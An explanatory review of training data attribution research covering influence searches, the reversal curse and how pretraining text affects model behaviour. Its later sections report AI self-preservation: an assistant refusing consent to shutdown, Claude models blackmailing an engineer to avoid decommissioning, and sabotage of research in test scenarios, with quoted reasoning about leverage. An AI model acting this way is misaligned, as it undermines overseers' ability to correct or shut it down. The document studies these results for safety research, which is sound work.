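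The benchmarks also differ in their models, corpora and queries, so this account is not certain, but it does give a practical rule. BM25 is hard to beat for finding documents that state a fact when the query contains a rare word, and it needs little compute. It ranks 5,000 documents for CATT's 200 queries in a few seconds, whereas the program that computed EK-FAC and two related scores ran for 39 hours on one graphics processor. Finding the documents that a behaviour depends on requires a method that uses the model, followed by retraining to check the result.

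### How far the methods agree

The choice of method would matter less if all the methods identified the same documents. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings and shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and used each method to score 1,000 random training documents for each query.

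Rankings from different families were only weakly correlated, and the correlation between gradients and embeddings was close to zero. The researchers also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would score higher, a test where guessing would be right half the time. Predictions were consistently more than 75 per cent accurate only within a family. Across families, accuracy passed 65 per cent only between shared words and embeddings.

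Even within the gradient family, a plain gradient product and the same product with the Hessian added gave almost uncorrelated full rankings, although the scores of one still predicted the other's pairwise choices quite well. One possible reason is that the two methods agreed on some queries and gave opposite orders on others. The average correlation would then be near zero, but the scores would still predict the choices because the prediction test fits each query separately and counts a reversed ranking as predictable.

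Schoenegger and Roth advise against replacing a method from one family with a method from another because it takes less compute. Their advice affects a common practice, since several of the searches over large corpora first used shared words or similar meaning to choose which documents to score by influence. However, the low agreement may be partly due to the test. Most of 1,000 random documents have little to do with any given query, and a user of a search cares about the few at the top. Two methods could rank the irrelevant documents differently and still find the same source.

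### From small tests to large pretraining runs

The log-odds correction formula holds for a model of any size, but how much it would help in pretraining depends on how well the model predicts the important tokens. CATT's models were trained on each document between 4 and 200 times, and the model in the FTRACE-TREX test was trained on its dataset about five times. A model that is trained only once on a pretraining corpus may give the key token of a rare document a probability of 0.3. The ordinary gradient then keeps 70 per cent of its size, so there is little to correct. For facts that appear in thousands of documents, the probability may be close to 1, and the correction could help a great deal. Nobody has yet tested this on a full pretraining corpus.

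The recall figures are less likely to carry over to a real corpus, because the searches covered so few documents. If a true document outranks 99 per cent of the others, about 25 wrong ones still rank above it among CATT's 2,500 documents. In a corpus of 365 million documents, such as the one Chang and colleagues searched, 3.65 million would rank above it, so a method can be nearly perfect on a benchmark and still be useless for finding one document in a real corpus.

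Fine-tuning on invented facts also produces unusual models. After training on CATT's documents, the Qwen model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 49.5 per cent to between 19.7 and 33.9 per cent. Its weights had changed a lot to fit at most 1,000 similar texts, and its gradients may behave differently from those of a model trained on varied text.

*Under the Influence* avoids that problem because its models learned from ordinary text in ordinary pretraining. But its largest corpus was about a thousandth the size of Olmo 3's, and some results were already changing with scale. Precision for reflexive pronouns was higher for the models trained on less text, and the larger models drew more on related constructions. If that trend continues, direct examples would make up an even smaller share of the top-ranked examples in a large model, and a benchmark that counts only direct examples would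 score this as a failure.

A better test would plant known documents in a long pretraining run and then use the attribution method to search the whole corpus for them. Runs like Bordt and Pawelczyk's already contain suitable documents. Searching their training data would show how high the planted documents rank when the corpus also contains hundreds of billions of ordinary tokens.

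## Facts learned in one direction, where searches and experiments agree

Researchers can check an attribution method by planting known documents, or by studying the same question with both an influence search and a training experiment and seeing whether the results match. Two teams working independently did the latter in 2023, asking whether a model that learns from its training text that A is B also learns that B is A.

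Someone who reads that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also say who the first woman in space was. Language models often can't, according to *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which gave the failure its name. The form "A is B" is only shorthand for such facts. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid statement. The reverse of "Alice's husband is Bob" is "Bob's wife is Alice".

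### Scoring sentences in both orders

Grosse and colleagues noticed the effect while reading the results of their influence searches. One query was "The first President of the United States was", completed by "George Washington". In the top sequences, a phrase like "first President of the United States" consistently came before the name. BM25 could not have revealed this pattern, because it ignores word order.

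The ranking alone doesn't prove that order matters, since web pages might simply put the office before the name more often. So the researchers wrote their own test sentences about things that don't exist, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". They never trained a model on these sentences. The influence formula needs only a sentence's gradient, so it can estimate the effect of adding any text at all. They used the Astrobia sentence as the query and scored variations of it:

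| Test sentence | Estimated influence |
|---|---|
| Reworded, with the name still last | High |
| Name removed | Near zero |
| Meaning changed | Reduced |
| Unrelated sentence | Near zero |
| Name first, then the office | Much lower |
| Name first, office removed | About the same as with the office |

An invented substance called gleem gave the same pattern. The last row shows that the sentence with the name first had some influence only because it contained the name, not because it linked the name to the office.

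Part of this follows from how language models train. Let $n$ be the name and $d$ the description. The losses on the two orders are

$$\ell(d,n) = -\ln p(d) - \ln p(n \mid d), \qquad \ell(n,d) = -\ln p(n) - \ln p(d \mid n)$$

The query's loss, $-\ln p(n \mid d)$, appears only in the first. In the second, the model predicts the name before it has seen the description, so training on that prediction can only make the name more likely in general. The other term, $-\ln p(d \mid n)$, could still help if the model used the same weights to get from the name to the description and back, but the low scores suggest that it mostly doesn't.

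Translation showed the same effect. When the query was an English passage followed by its Mandarin translation, most of the 100 most influential sequences also had the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that putting the Mandarin first cut the influence at least tenfold, but in their printed example the score fell only from 0.116 to 0.030. A sequence with only the Mandarin scored 0.020, so most of the 0.030 may come from the Mandarin text. Subtracting 0.020 from both scores leaves 0.096 and 0.010, close to a tenfold drop.

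### Training on invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues instead trained models on facts about celebrities invented by GPT-4, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They divided the facts into three groups of 30. One group always gave the name first and another always gave the description first. The third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, to show the models that such facts can appear either way round. They used 30 paraphrases for each order used for a fact, making 3,600 short documents in total.

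They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes on this text, with three seeds for each size, then tested them on new wordings in both directions. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave these percentages of correct answers:

| Order in the training documents | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

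The 50.0 is low partly because an answer had to match exactly, which is harder for a description than for a name.

Even with an accuracy of zero, training could have made the correct name more likely without making it the top answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any of the 12 models. Each comparison covered only 30 facts, so it could have missed a small effect, but in 11 of the models the correct name was slightly less likely on average than the random one.

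None of the changes tried, including other training settings, a different family of models and a set of 40,000 documents, helped the models reverse statements they had learned in training. Yet the GPT-3 models reversed a statement correctly at least 96 per cent of the time when it was in the prompt.

### Real celebrities and their parents

The same researchers also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named the parent correctly 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then gave it each parent's name and asked for a child. GPT-4 named the celebrity for only 33 per cent of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him when asked for her son.

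The gap between 79 and 33 per cent is hard to interpret. The second test used only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly, so it left out any pair for which GPT-4 could name the child but not the parent. GPT-4 might also have declined some questions because of training to protect people's privacy. Llama-1 base models, which had no such training and weren't used to select the pairs, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

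Even so, the researchers could not see GPT-4's training data. They suspect that few documents mention the parent before the celebrity, but they call the experiment an indirect test and its conclusions tentative.

### Why the agreement matters

Each of the two main results makes up for a weakness in the other. Grosse and colleagues found the order effect in real pretraining text, but their influence scores are approximations that leave out the attention layers. If models transferred facts between directions through those layers, the scores would not show it. This omission can't explain Berglund and colleagues' result, because they trained whole models and measured the answers. But they used a few invented facts, added in fine-tuning, which might behave differently from facts learned in pretraining. The influence scores for real documents make this less likely.

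Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each method would show an order effect nine times in ten if the effect were real and three times in ten if it were not. Starting from even odds, a positive result from one method raises the probability that the effect is real to 75 per cent. A positive result from the second method raises it to 90 per cent if the methods' errors are independent, but adds nothing if the methods are always wrong together.

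These two methods are not fully independent, because both start from a finished model. Influence functions estimate a small change around its weights, and fine-tuning adds facts to it. Both could therefore miss an ability to reverse facts that develops only over a long training run, as Grosse and colleagues note. Experiments that train models from scratch test this better, and Berglund and colleagues report that Allen-Zhu and Li ran some at about the same time. Those models, trained on invented data, also failed completely in the reverse direction.

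The two studies also agree only on the direction of the effect. An influence score estimates how much one more document would change a log-probability, while accuracy measures how often a model answers correctly after many repetitions, so neither can be used to predict the size of the other. Neither study established why models store facts this way.

### Whether newer models still fail

The 2023 models are out of date, but the effect has persisted in controlled tests. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, an open Google model, on invented facts, including those about the fictional celebrities. Many facts appeared in both orders, to teach the model that the relations were reversible. After ordinary training, the model's accuracy was still close to zero when it was tested in reverse on facts it had seen in only one order.

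Large models do much better on real facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club. They first checked whether a model could produce each fact when given the article's text up to that point. On the facts it could produce, GPT-5 without reasoning correctly answered 82.9 per cent of questions in the article's order and 74 per cent in reverse. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

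This result doesn't show that GPT-5 learned to reverse facts, because a fact on Wikipedia probably appears elsewhere in the training data in the other order, and the model may have learned each direction separately. The invented facts rule out that possibility, so the two results can both be right.

Calderon and colleagues argue that models store the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it. Their evidence is that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the model could choose from a list of answers. But a model could also answer those questions using only the original direction. If "Oasis" is among the options, it can recall where Oasis first played and check whether that matches the question. A model that reasons before answering could do the same by listing bands and checking each one.

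### Training data that removes the effect

The simplest remedy is to add the missing order to the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' performance on reversal tasks.

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested a subtler method, which shows the model a sentence with parts hidden, followed by the complete sentence, and trains it to predict only the complete version. If the hidden part is the name, the model reads the description before it has to predict the name. The method raised Gemma's reverse accuracy to 45.0 per cent on the fictional celebrities and 16.7 per cent on comparisons between nonsense words. When the researchers never hid the name that the reverse question asked for, accuracy fell to zero. The model had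 to be trained to predict the name from the rest of the fact, as the loss formulas above would suggest.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got part of the way without any reversed facts. They fine-tuned a one-billion-weight Llama model on 100 invented couples, using three kinds of statement:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
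- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The second and third statements are true whoever Alice married, yet accuracy on questions like "The wife of Bob is?" rose from near zero to about 50 per cent. The model apparently learned to treat "Alice's husband" and "Bob" as the same person, so it applied what it had learned about the wife of one to the other.

Replacing the second statement with "The name of Alice is Alice" made the method fail, even though the model still had to predict Alice's name. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, ranging from 12 to 55 per cent across the settings tested. Some wrong answers came from a shortcut in which the model copied the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

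### What might cause it

Grosse and colleagues suggested an explanation in 2023. A model processes its input words starting in its lower layers, but works out the details of the next word in its upper layers. In "George Washington was the first President", the name is part of the input, so training adjusts how the lower layers represent Washington. To complete "The first President was", the model has to produce the name from its upper layers. Those layers have separate weights, so training on the name as input doesn't directly update how the model predicts it.

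Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained small transformers from scratch on many facts in both directions, then tested them on facts that had appeared in only one direction. When each person or thing was a single symbol with its own representation, the models learned to reverse, and the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer was between 0.81 and 0.98. When each had a two-part name whose parts were shared with others, like a first name and surname, ordinary models scored 0.0 per cent.

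A redesigned model that predicted internal representations instead of words could reverse facts even with two-part names. This supports the idea that ordinary models represent someone differently when reading a name and when predicting it. But performance fell as more people shared parts of their names, which points to a second problem. Let $a$ be the model's representation of one person, $\alpha$ the activity of the neurons that produce it, and $g_a$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $a$. Let $\beta$ and $g_b$ be the same quantities for another person in the same batch. In a simplified layer, a training step of size $\eta$ changes $a$ by

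$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 g_a - \eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\,g_b$$

The second term is interference. Similar names activate overlapping neurons, so $\alpha\cdot\beta$ is large and learning about one person also shifts the representation of the other.

Ma and colleagues also found that their method worked less well with longer names, falling from nearly 100 per cent with names of one token to about 50 per cent with two and 10 per cent with three. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer trained on facts in one direction gives the correct name exactly the same score as every other candidate when the question is reversed. Berglund and colleagues' models likewise showed no detectable preference for the correct name. The proof assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which is at best roughly true of a real model.

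Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that even their models that answered in both directions probably store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. The models' internal states when recalling a fact were far from those when recalling its reverse. A simple linear classifier also could not reliably tell whether a step between states led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. The classifier could, however, have missed a more complicated link.

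## Whether stories about hostile AI make models misbehave

The order effect is a narrow claim, and a search and an experiment tested it in nearly the same form. A broader claim about training data has attracted more public attention. Novels, films and essays have long described machines that resist being switched off, and language models train on a great deal of this writing. According to the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, a model learns from such text what AI systems do, then does the same when a prompt tells it that it is one. (A misaligned system acts against the intentions of the people it serves.)

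### Documents behind a refusal to be shut down

A user told an early Anthropic assistant that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning and wanted to continue. Grosse and colleagues searched for the pretraining text that made this reply more likely. In their smallest model, the top sequences had little in common with the reply beyond a shared phrase. One was about the Church of England in the American colonies, and another about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing".

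The largest model's top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave the ship's computer, Hal, behind. Hal has enjoyed working with them, is sorry that they can't stay and asks for their reasons. The next sequence was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. In a separate search, limited to text that shared words with the query, the top result was a comic dialogue between the organs of a chronically ill person. Grosse and colleagues describe the top results as largely science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living thing, often with some desire to survive.

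None of these three examples contains a hostile machine. Hal is lonely in this scene rather than dangerous, and the other two have no AI in them. They suggest that the refusal drew on text about anyone wanting to go on living, not only AIs.

Two other queries fit the hypothesis better. In one, the assistant's stated goal was to become superintelligent and acquire resources. In the other, its plan for making paperclips included defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. For both, the largest model's top sequences were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI. One article explained that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its own off switch. The article's score of 0.088 means that one more copy of it in the training data would make the whole reply about 9 per cent more likely. Because these articles are non-fiction warnings, the ranking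 doesn't single out fiction even for these two queries.

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports that the ten most influential English sequences for the large model also influenced Korean and Turkish translations of the shutdown exchange, so shared wording can't explain the model's results. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions at an abstract level. If it had been planning how to survive, they would have expected text about complex plans among the most influential sequences, but they found none. They call this weak evidence against planning, because an ability to plan could come from a huge number of documents, each with a tiny influence score.

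The ranking doesn't show that the assistant would have agreed to the shutdown if nobody had written science fiction. The passages about the desert and the illness could have supplied the same theme, just as nineteen documents can make up for the loss of a twentieth. Because the scores came from pretrained models, all smaller than the assistant, Grosse and colleagues claim only to explain why such a reply was possible before fine-tuning, not why the assistant gave it.

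### Pretraining with more or less text about AI

To find out whether a model depends on such text, researchers have to train one without it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with models of 6.9 billion weights. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining text, and the researchers varied what it read about AI:

- The baseline model trained on the ordinary text.
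- For the filtered model, they removed most documents that mention AI.
- For the hostile-AI model, they added synthetic documents in which an AI takes a misaligned action, amounting to about 1 per cent of the tokens.
- For the aligned-AI model, they added a similar amount of text in which an AI faces the same choices and acts well.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 dilemmas, each with two possible answers, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from essays, interviews and a textbook on AI safety. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. For 2,671 of the dilemmas, the researchers had language models write roughly 2,800 documents of each kind describing similar situations. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect extends to situations the documents didn't cover. The table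 gives the percentage of misaligned choices, averaged over four wordings and both orders of the answers.

| Model | Matching documents | No matching documents | Matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Hostile-AI documents added | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9 | 6 | 13 |

The first two rows support the hypothesis, since the model trained on little text about AI made fewer misaligned choices. The third row gives it much less support. The hostile documents raised the rate by 6 points on the questions they matched and did not raise it on the others. After post-training, the hostile-AI model was less misaligned than the baseline. The same was true when the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless (21 against 34 per cent). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour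 may make it easier to train that behaviour out of a model, as earlier research on toxic text found.

The hostile documents did have a lasting effect when they came late in training. Tice and colleagues trained one model on them only during midtraining and another only during a final stage of 1 billion tokens, half of them from hostile documents. These models chose the misaligned answer 67 and 74 per cent of the time. After post-training, they still chose it 45 and 46 per cent of the time, compared with 35 for the baseline, and they also did worse than the baseline on the questions without matching documents. This is the best evidence in the study that text about hostile AI can make a finished assistant worse. But stories in an ordinary corpus are scattered through trillions of tokens, not concentrated near the end of training.

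The timing of the hostile documents also had an effect that nobody has explained. The model that read them throughout pretraining and midtraining ended at 51 per cent, while the one that read them only in midtraining ended at 67 per cent, despite seeing a tenth as many. Chance may be part of the explanation. A full run cost about $35,000, so Tice and colleagues trained only one model per corpus, and their error bars reflect only changes in the wording and order of the test. The random seed is unlikely to explain a drop from 45 to 9 per cent, but it might explain differences of 6 or 8 points.

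Post-training can also matter as much as documents about aligned AI. The seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant was not trained on those documents, yet it chose the misaligned answer 15 per cent of the time, close to the aligned-AI model's 13 per cent.

### What the filter removed

The filter is the part of the study that comes closest to testing ordinary stories. It used word lists to remove any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "transformer", or that mentioned a robot or an AI together with a word such as "dangerous" or "kills". Tice and colleagues wanted to miss as little as possible, so they adjusted the lists until the filter caught all 230 of their labelled examples of machines in conflict with people.

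The filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, including a news report on a university's public discussion of military ethics and, presumably, pages about electrical transformers. The researchers replaced the flagged text by repeating some of the remaining data.

The drop from 45 to 31 per cent therefore came from removing nearly everything about AI, and much other text too. Removing hostile stories may have caused it, but so may removing essays on AI risk or neutral news about technology. The cause is even less certain because, in a personality test before post-training, the filtered model scored higher than the baseline on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues suspect that it had learned too little about how an AI system should behave, which moved its answers closer to chance.

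The multiple-choice format causes a smaller problem. A model that always picked the first answer would score 50 per cent, because the misaligned answer comes first half the time. The baseline had the strongest preference for one position, which would pull its score towards 50. For most wordings, the models chose the first answer between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent, this preference could explain about 4 points of the 14-point gap between the baseline and the filtered model.

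The test is a less clear guide to conduct. Tice and colleagues checked the questions on GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. It chose the misaligned answer less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This shows that the questions have clear answers, but also that a model's score can go from one extreme to the other depending on the character it is playing, without any change to its weights. For a base model, the test measures what the model predicts an AI would do, which is what the hypothesis is about. It does not show whether the model would act that way during a long task, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak to test this.

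### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

Anthropic has studied such conduct in a fictional scenario where the model works through a company's emails and learns that it is about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4. Models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards never blackmailed anyone in the test.

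A longer technical post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considers three possible reasons for the blackmail:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless accidentally encouraged it.
2. It was a side effect of other training, such as training for skills.
3. The safety training had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

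Kutasov and colleagues think the third is largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, whereas in the blackmail test the model acts on its own and uses software tools. They argue that the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it with the behaviour that its pretraining text makes likely for an AI.

In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This suggests that the safety training was tied to the character of Claude and had less effect when the model played another character. But the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, and the comparison doesn't show where the other characters' behaviour came from.

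The researchers then tried to change the model's expectations directly. They had a pretrained model write stories about an AI that acts in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. The stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of them, and then on ordinary chat examples, significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests.

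A larger collection, which combined documents discussing the constitution with positive stories, worked better, reducing the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The 65 per cent rate comes from an experimental model with only light chat training, not a released version of Claude. The documents also explained Anthropic's principles at length, so the fall can't be attributed to the stories alone. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

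Tice and colleagues had much less success with fiction. They rewrote 5,219 public-domain stories to include a good AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. These stories, totalling 881 million tokens, did much worse than documents about high-stakes choices. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's result, because the models, tests and stories all differed. Anthropic's stories described the AI's motives and inner life in detail, which may matter more than the number of tokens. Kutasov and colleagues say they are uncertain what a story needs to work.

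### From "most likely learned" to "the original source"

Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories". The sentence is about expectations, and it introduces the experiment with new stories. Anthropic's public summary traces the blackmail to the pretrained model but doesn't mention science fiction or evil AI.

The company went further on X. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes its statement that "the original source of the behaviour was internet text" portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. The statement begins with "We believe", so it is still an opinion, but it attributes the blackmail itself to one kind of text rather than expressing a general expectation.

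Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes both wordings. The Next Web (2026) left out the uncertainty when it described the test, writing that "Claude did what the stories said it would do".

The technical post contains no evidence that justifies the stronger wording. Kutasov and colleagues don't report searching Claude's pretraining data for documents that influenced the blackmail, or pretraining a model without stories about hostile AI. All their experiments changed what a model learned after its original pretraining. The results show what can reduce the behaviour, and its origin is inferred from them.

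### Why a remedy doesn't identify the cause

Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. New stories could likewise reduce blackmail whatever had produced it. Let $m(h,a)$ be the rate of misaligned behaviour, where $h$ is 1 if the corpus contains the old text about AI and 0 if it doesn't, and $a$ is 1 if researchers have added text about aligned AI. Anthropic measured

$$m(1,1) - m(1,0) = 19 - 65 = -46 \text{ points}$$

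The claim about the original source concerns a different comparison, $m(1,0) - m(0,0)$, and Anthropic had no model with $h = 0$.

Tice and colleagues measured all four combinations, although their filter removed more than hostile stories. These are the base models' percentages of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents:

| Old text about AI | Nothing added | Aligned-AI documents added | Change |
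|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 44.7 | 9.2 | −35.5 |
| Mostly removed | 30.9 | 4.2 | −26.7 |

Aligned-AI documents reduced the misalignment rate by 27 points even in a model that had read hardly anything about AI, so three quarters of their benefit did not come from correcting the old text. The share was similar after post-training, when the documents lowered the rate by 22 points in the model trained on the old text and by 15 in the other. Removing the old text lowered the rate by 14 points, so the fall of some 36 points in the top row should not be read as the amount of misalignment that text caused.

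Kutasov and colleagues' other remedies lead to the same conclusion. The most efficient one uses conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of these conversations cut Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour in three tests from 22 to about 1 per cent. The conversations contain no stories about AI. Their success is consistent with gaps in the safety training, but it doesn't show which pretraining text shaped the model's behaviour in those gaps.

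The story experiment is still some evidence for the hypothesis, which would have been much weaker if pretraining-style text about AI had made no difference to the blackmail. The effect also persisted when Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Claude model further on tasks meant to teach harmlessness. Versions trained on the constitution documents continued to do better than the one that wasn't, though that one also improved.

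This is good evidence against the first of their three explanations, since the safety training reduced misbehaviour instead of encouraging it. It is weaker evidence against the second, because the run did not include the reinforcement-learning tasks that teach coding and other skills. On balance, the experiments make it likely that pretraining contributed to the blackmail, but they provide much less evidence about which documents were responsible.

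### Other possible sources

Thrillers about people are one possible source of the behaviour. The test has a secret affair, a deadline and a character with something to lose, and in many novels that character would use the secret. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats the prompt as the start of a drama. If they are right, it doesn't need to have read about a machine doing this. The effect of the name fits this explanation equally well, because an AI with an unfamiliar name is just another character. The passage about a man in the desert, near the top of Grosse and colleagues' ranking, also fits.

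Non-fiction about AI is another possible source of misbehaviour. Essays on AI safety explain that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being shut down, an argument known as instrumental convergence. The online essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (a term for ideas that come true because people spread them) treats these essays separately from fiction. Its author would, with some hesitation, exclude from pretraining stories like those about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The author would keep the explanations of instrumental convergence, partly because related principles would be hard to remove anyway. Anthropic's phrase "internet text" covers both kinds of writing, but filtering out only the fiction would leave the arguments in place.

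The model may also have arrived at blackmail by reasoning from its instructions. In one version of the test, the prompt gave it the goal of serving American interests. Kutasov and colleagues print a sample of its reasoning, which includes the points that being decommissioned would stop it from serving those interests and that the affair gives it leverage. A model could reach this conclusion through ordinary means-end reasoning learned from history, business or chess. It could also be repeating an argument from an essay on AI risk, and the transcript would look the same in both cases.

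### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could run a quick test by rewriting Anthropic's stories with a human in place of the AI, keeping the same choices and reasons, and training a second model on them. If the human stories reduced blackmail just as much, the benefit would come from ethical reasoning in general rather than from new expectations about AI. This would clarify why the stories work, but it wouldn't show where the blackmail came from.

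For that, researchers would have to pretrain models on corpora that differ in one kind of text at a time. The rival explanations predict different results:

| Main source of the blackmail | What should lower the rate |
|---|---|
| Stories about hostile AI | Removing those stories |
| Essays about AI risk | Removing those essays |
| Stories about people who blackmail or fight to survive | Removing those stories |
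| Reasoning from the goal in the prompt | Leaving the goal out of the prompt |
| Training for skills | Leaving out the tasks responsible |

Every corpus would have to keep its neutral text about AI, unlike Tice and colleagues' filtered one. Where possible, editing a story would be better than deleting it, for example by changing a murderous computer into a murderous butler, so that the model still trains on the same plot and the same number of tokens. Another corpus should have the same amount of text removed at random, to measure the effect of removal itself.

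Stories about AI, essays and thrillers may substitute for one another, so one corpus should leave out all three. All the models would need the same post-training, including one version with chat-only safety training like Claude 4's. They would also have to take both the blackmail test itself and a multiple-choice test.

Adding an unaltered corpus for comparison brings the total to six. With three seeds for each corpus, the experiment would take 18 pretraining runs and cost about $630,000 at Tice and colleagues' cost per model. But models of that size can't do the long tool-use tasks that the blackmail test requires, so the experiment would need larger models and a larger budget.

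## Searching first, then intervening on what the search finds

People thought of the rival explanations for Claude's blackmail by thinking about the test, but a search of the training data can suggest others. Researchers can then change the data that the search ranks highest, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes. Several teams have done both steps, changing anything from single tokens to whole genres of web text.

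### Toxic documents and toxic tokens

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) looked for the training text that leads a model to write toxic text. They trained Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights, on one billion tokens of web text. They averaged the gradients from a public collection of prompts with toxic continuations into a single query, then used EK-FAC to score every training document against it. They removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch. Removing up to 10 per cent of the documents cut toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half cut it by 33 per cent, but also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

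One problem was that the search scored whole documents by adding up their tokens' scores, and most of the tokens around an insult are harmless. Suppose one document has 20 abusive tokens that score 1 each and 980 others that score −0.02 each, for a total of 0.4. A second document has 1,000 ordinary tokens that score 0.01 each, for a total of 10. Filtering by total score would remove the harmless document first. Removing the abusive one would also discard 980 tokens of useful text.

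Coalson and colleagues therefore changed the procedure:

1. They scored each token by its influence on toxic continuations minus its influence on non-toxic ones, so that common words like "the" largely cancel out.
2. They marked the top 1 per cent of tokens, then ranked documents by how many marked tokens they contained and how high those tokens scored. A single odd token in a harmless document then counts for little.
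3. They went down this ranking and selected the marked tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2 per cent of the corpus.
4. They trained a new model to make the selected tokens less likely.

If $T$ is the set of selected tokens and $p_j$ the probability the model gives token $j$, the new loss is

$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\ln p_j \;+\; \lambda\sum_{j\in T}\ln p_j$$

with $\lambda = 1$. Deleting a token from the loss would give it a weight of 0, while this penalty gives it a weight of −1. The reason for the penalty is that a model trained without the selected tokens could still learn from toxic text that the search missed.

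The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The toxicity filter removed whole documents that a text classifier rated as toxic and put clean text in their place.

| Model | Treatment | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | None | 56.0% | 25.8 |
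| Pythia-160M | Toxicity filter | 30.4% | 25.6 |
| Pythia-160M | Penalty on selected tokens | 5.4% | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 59.3% | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Toxicity filter | 35.0% | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Penalty on selected tokens | 8.5% | 23.0 |

Across four models, the penalty made toxic continuations 7 to 10 times less common and cut the worst toxicity score for each prompt, averaged over prompts, by a factor of 4 to 5.5. With a different classifier, used to detect subtler toxicity such as stereotypes, the share of toxic continuations from a one-billion-weight model fell by a factor of only 2.4. Ordinary prediction worsened only slightly for Pythia-160M, but Llama's perplexity rose by 29 per cent.

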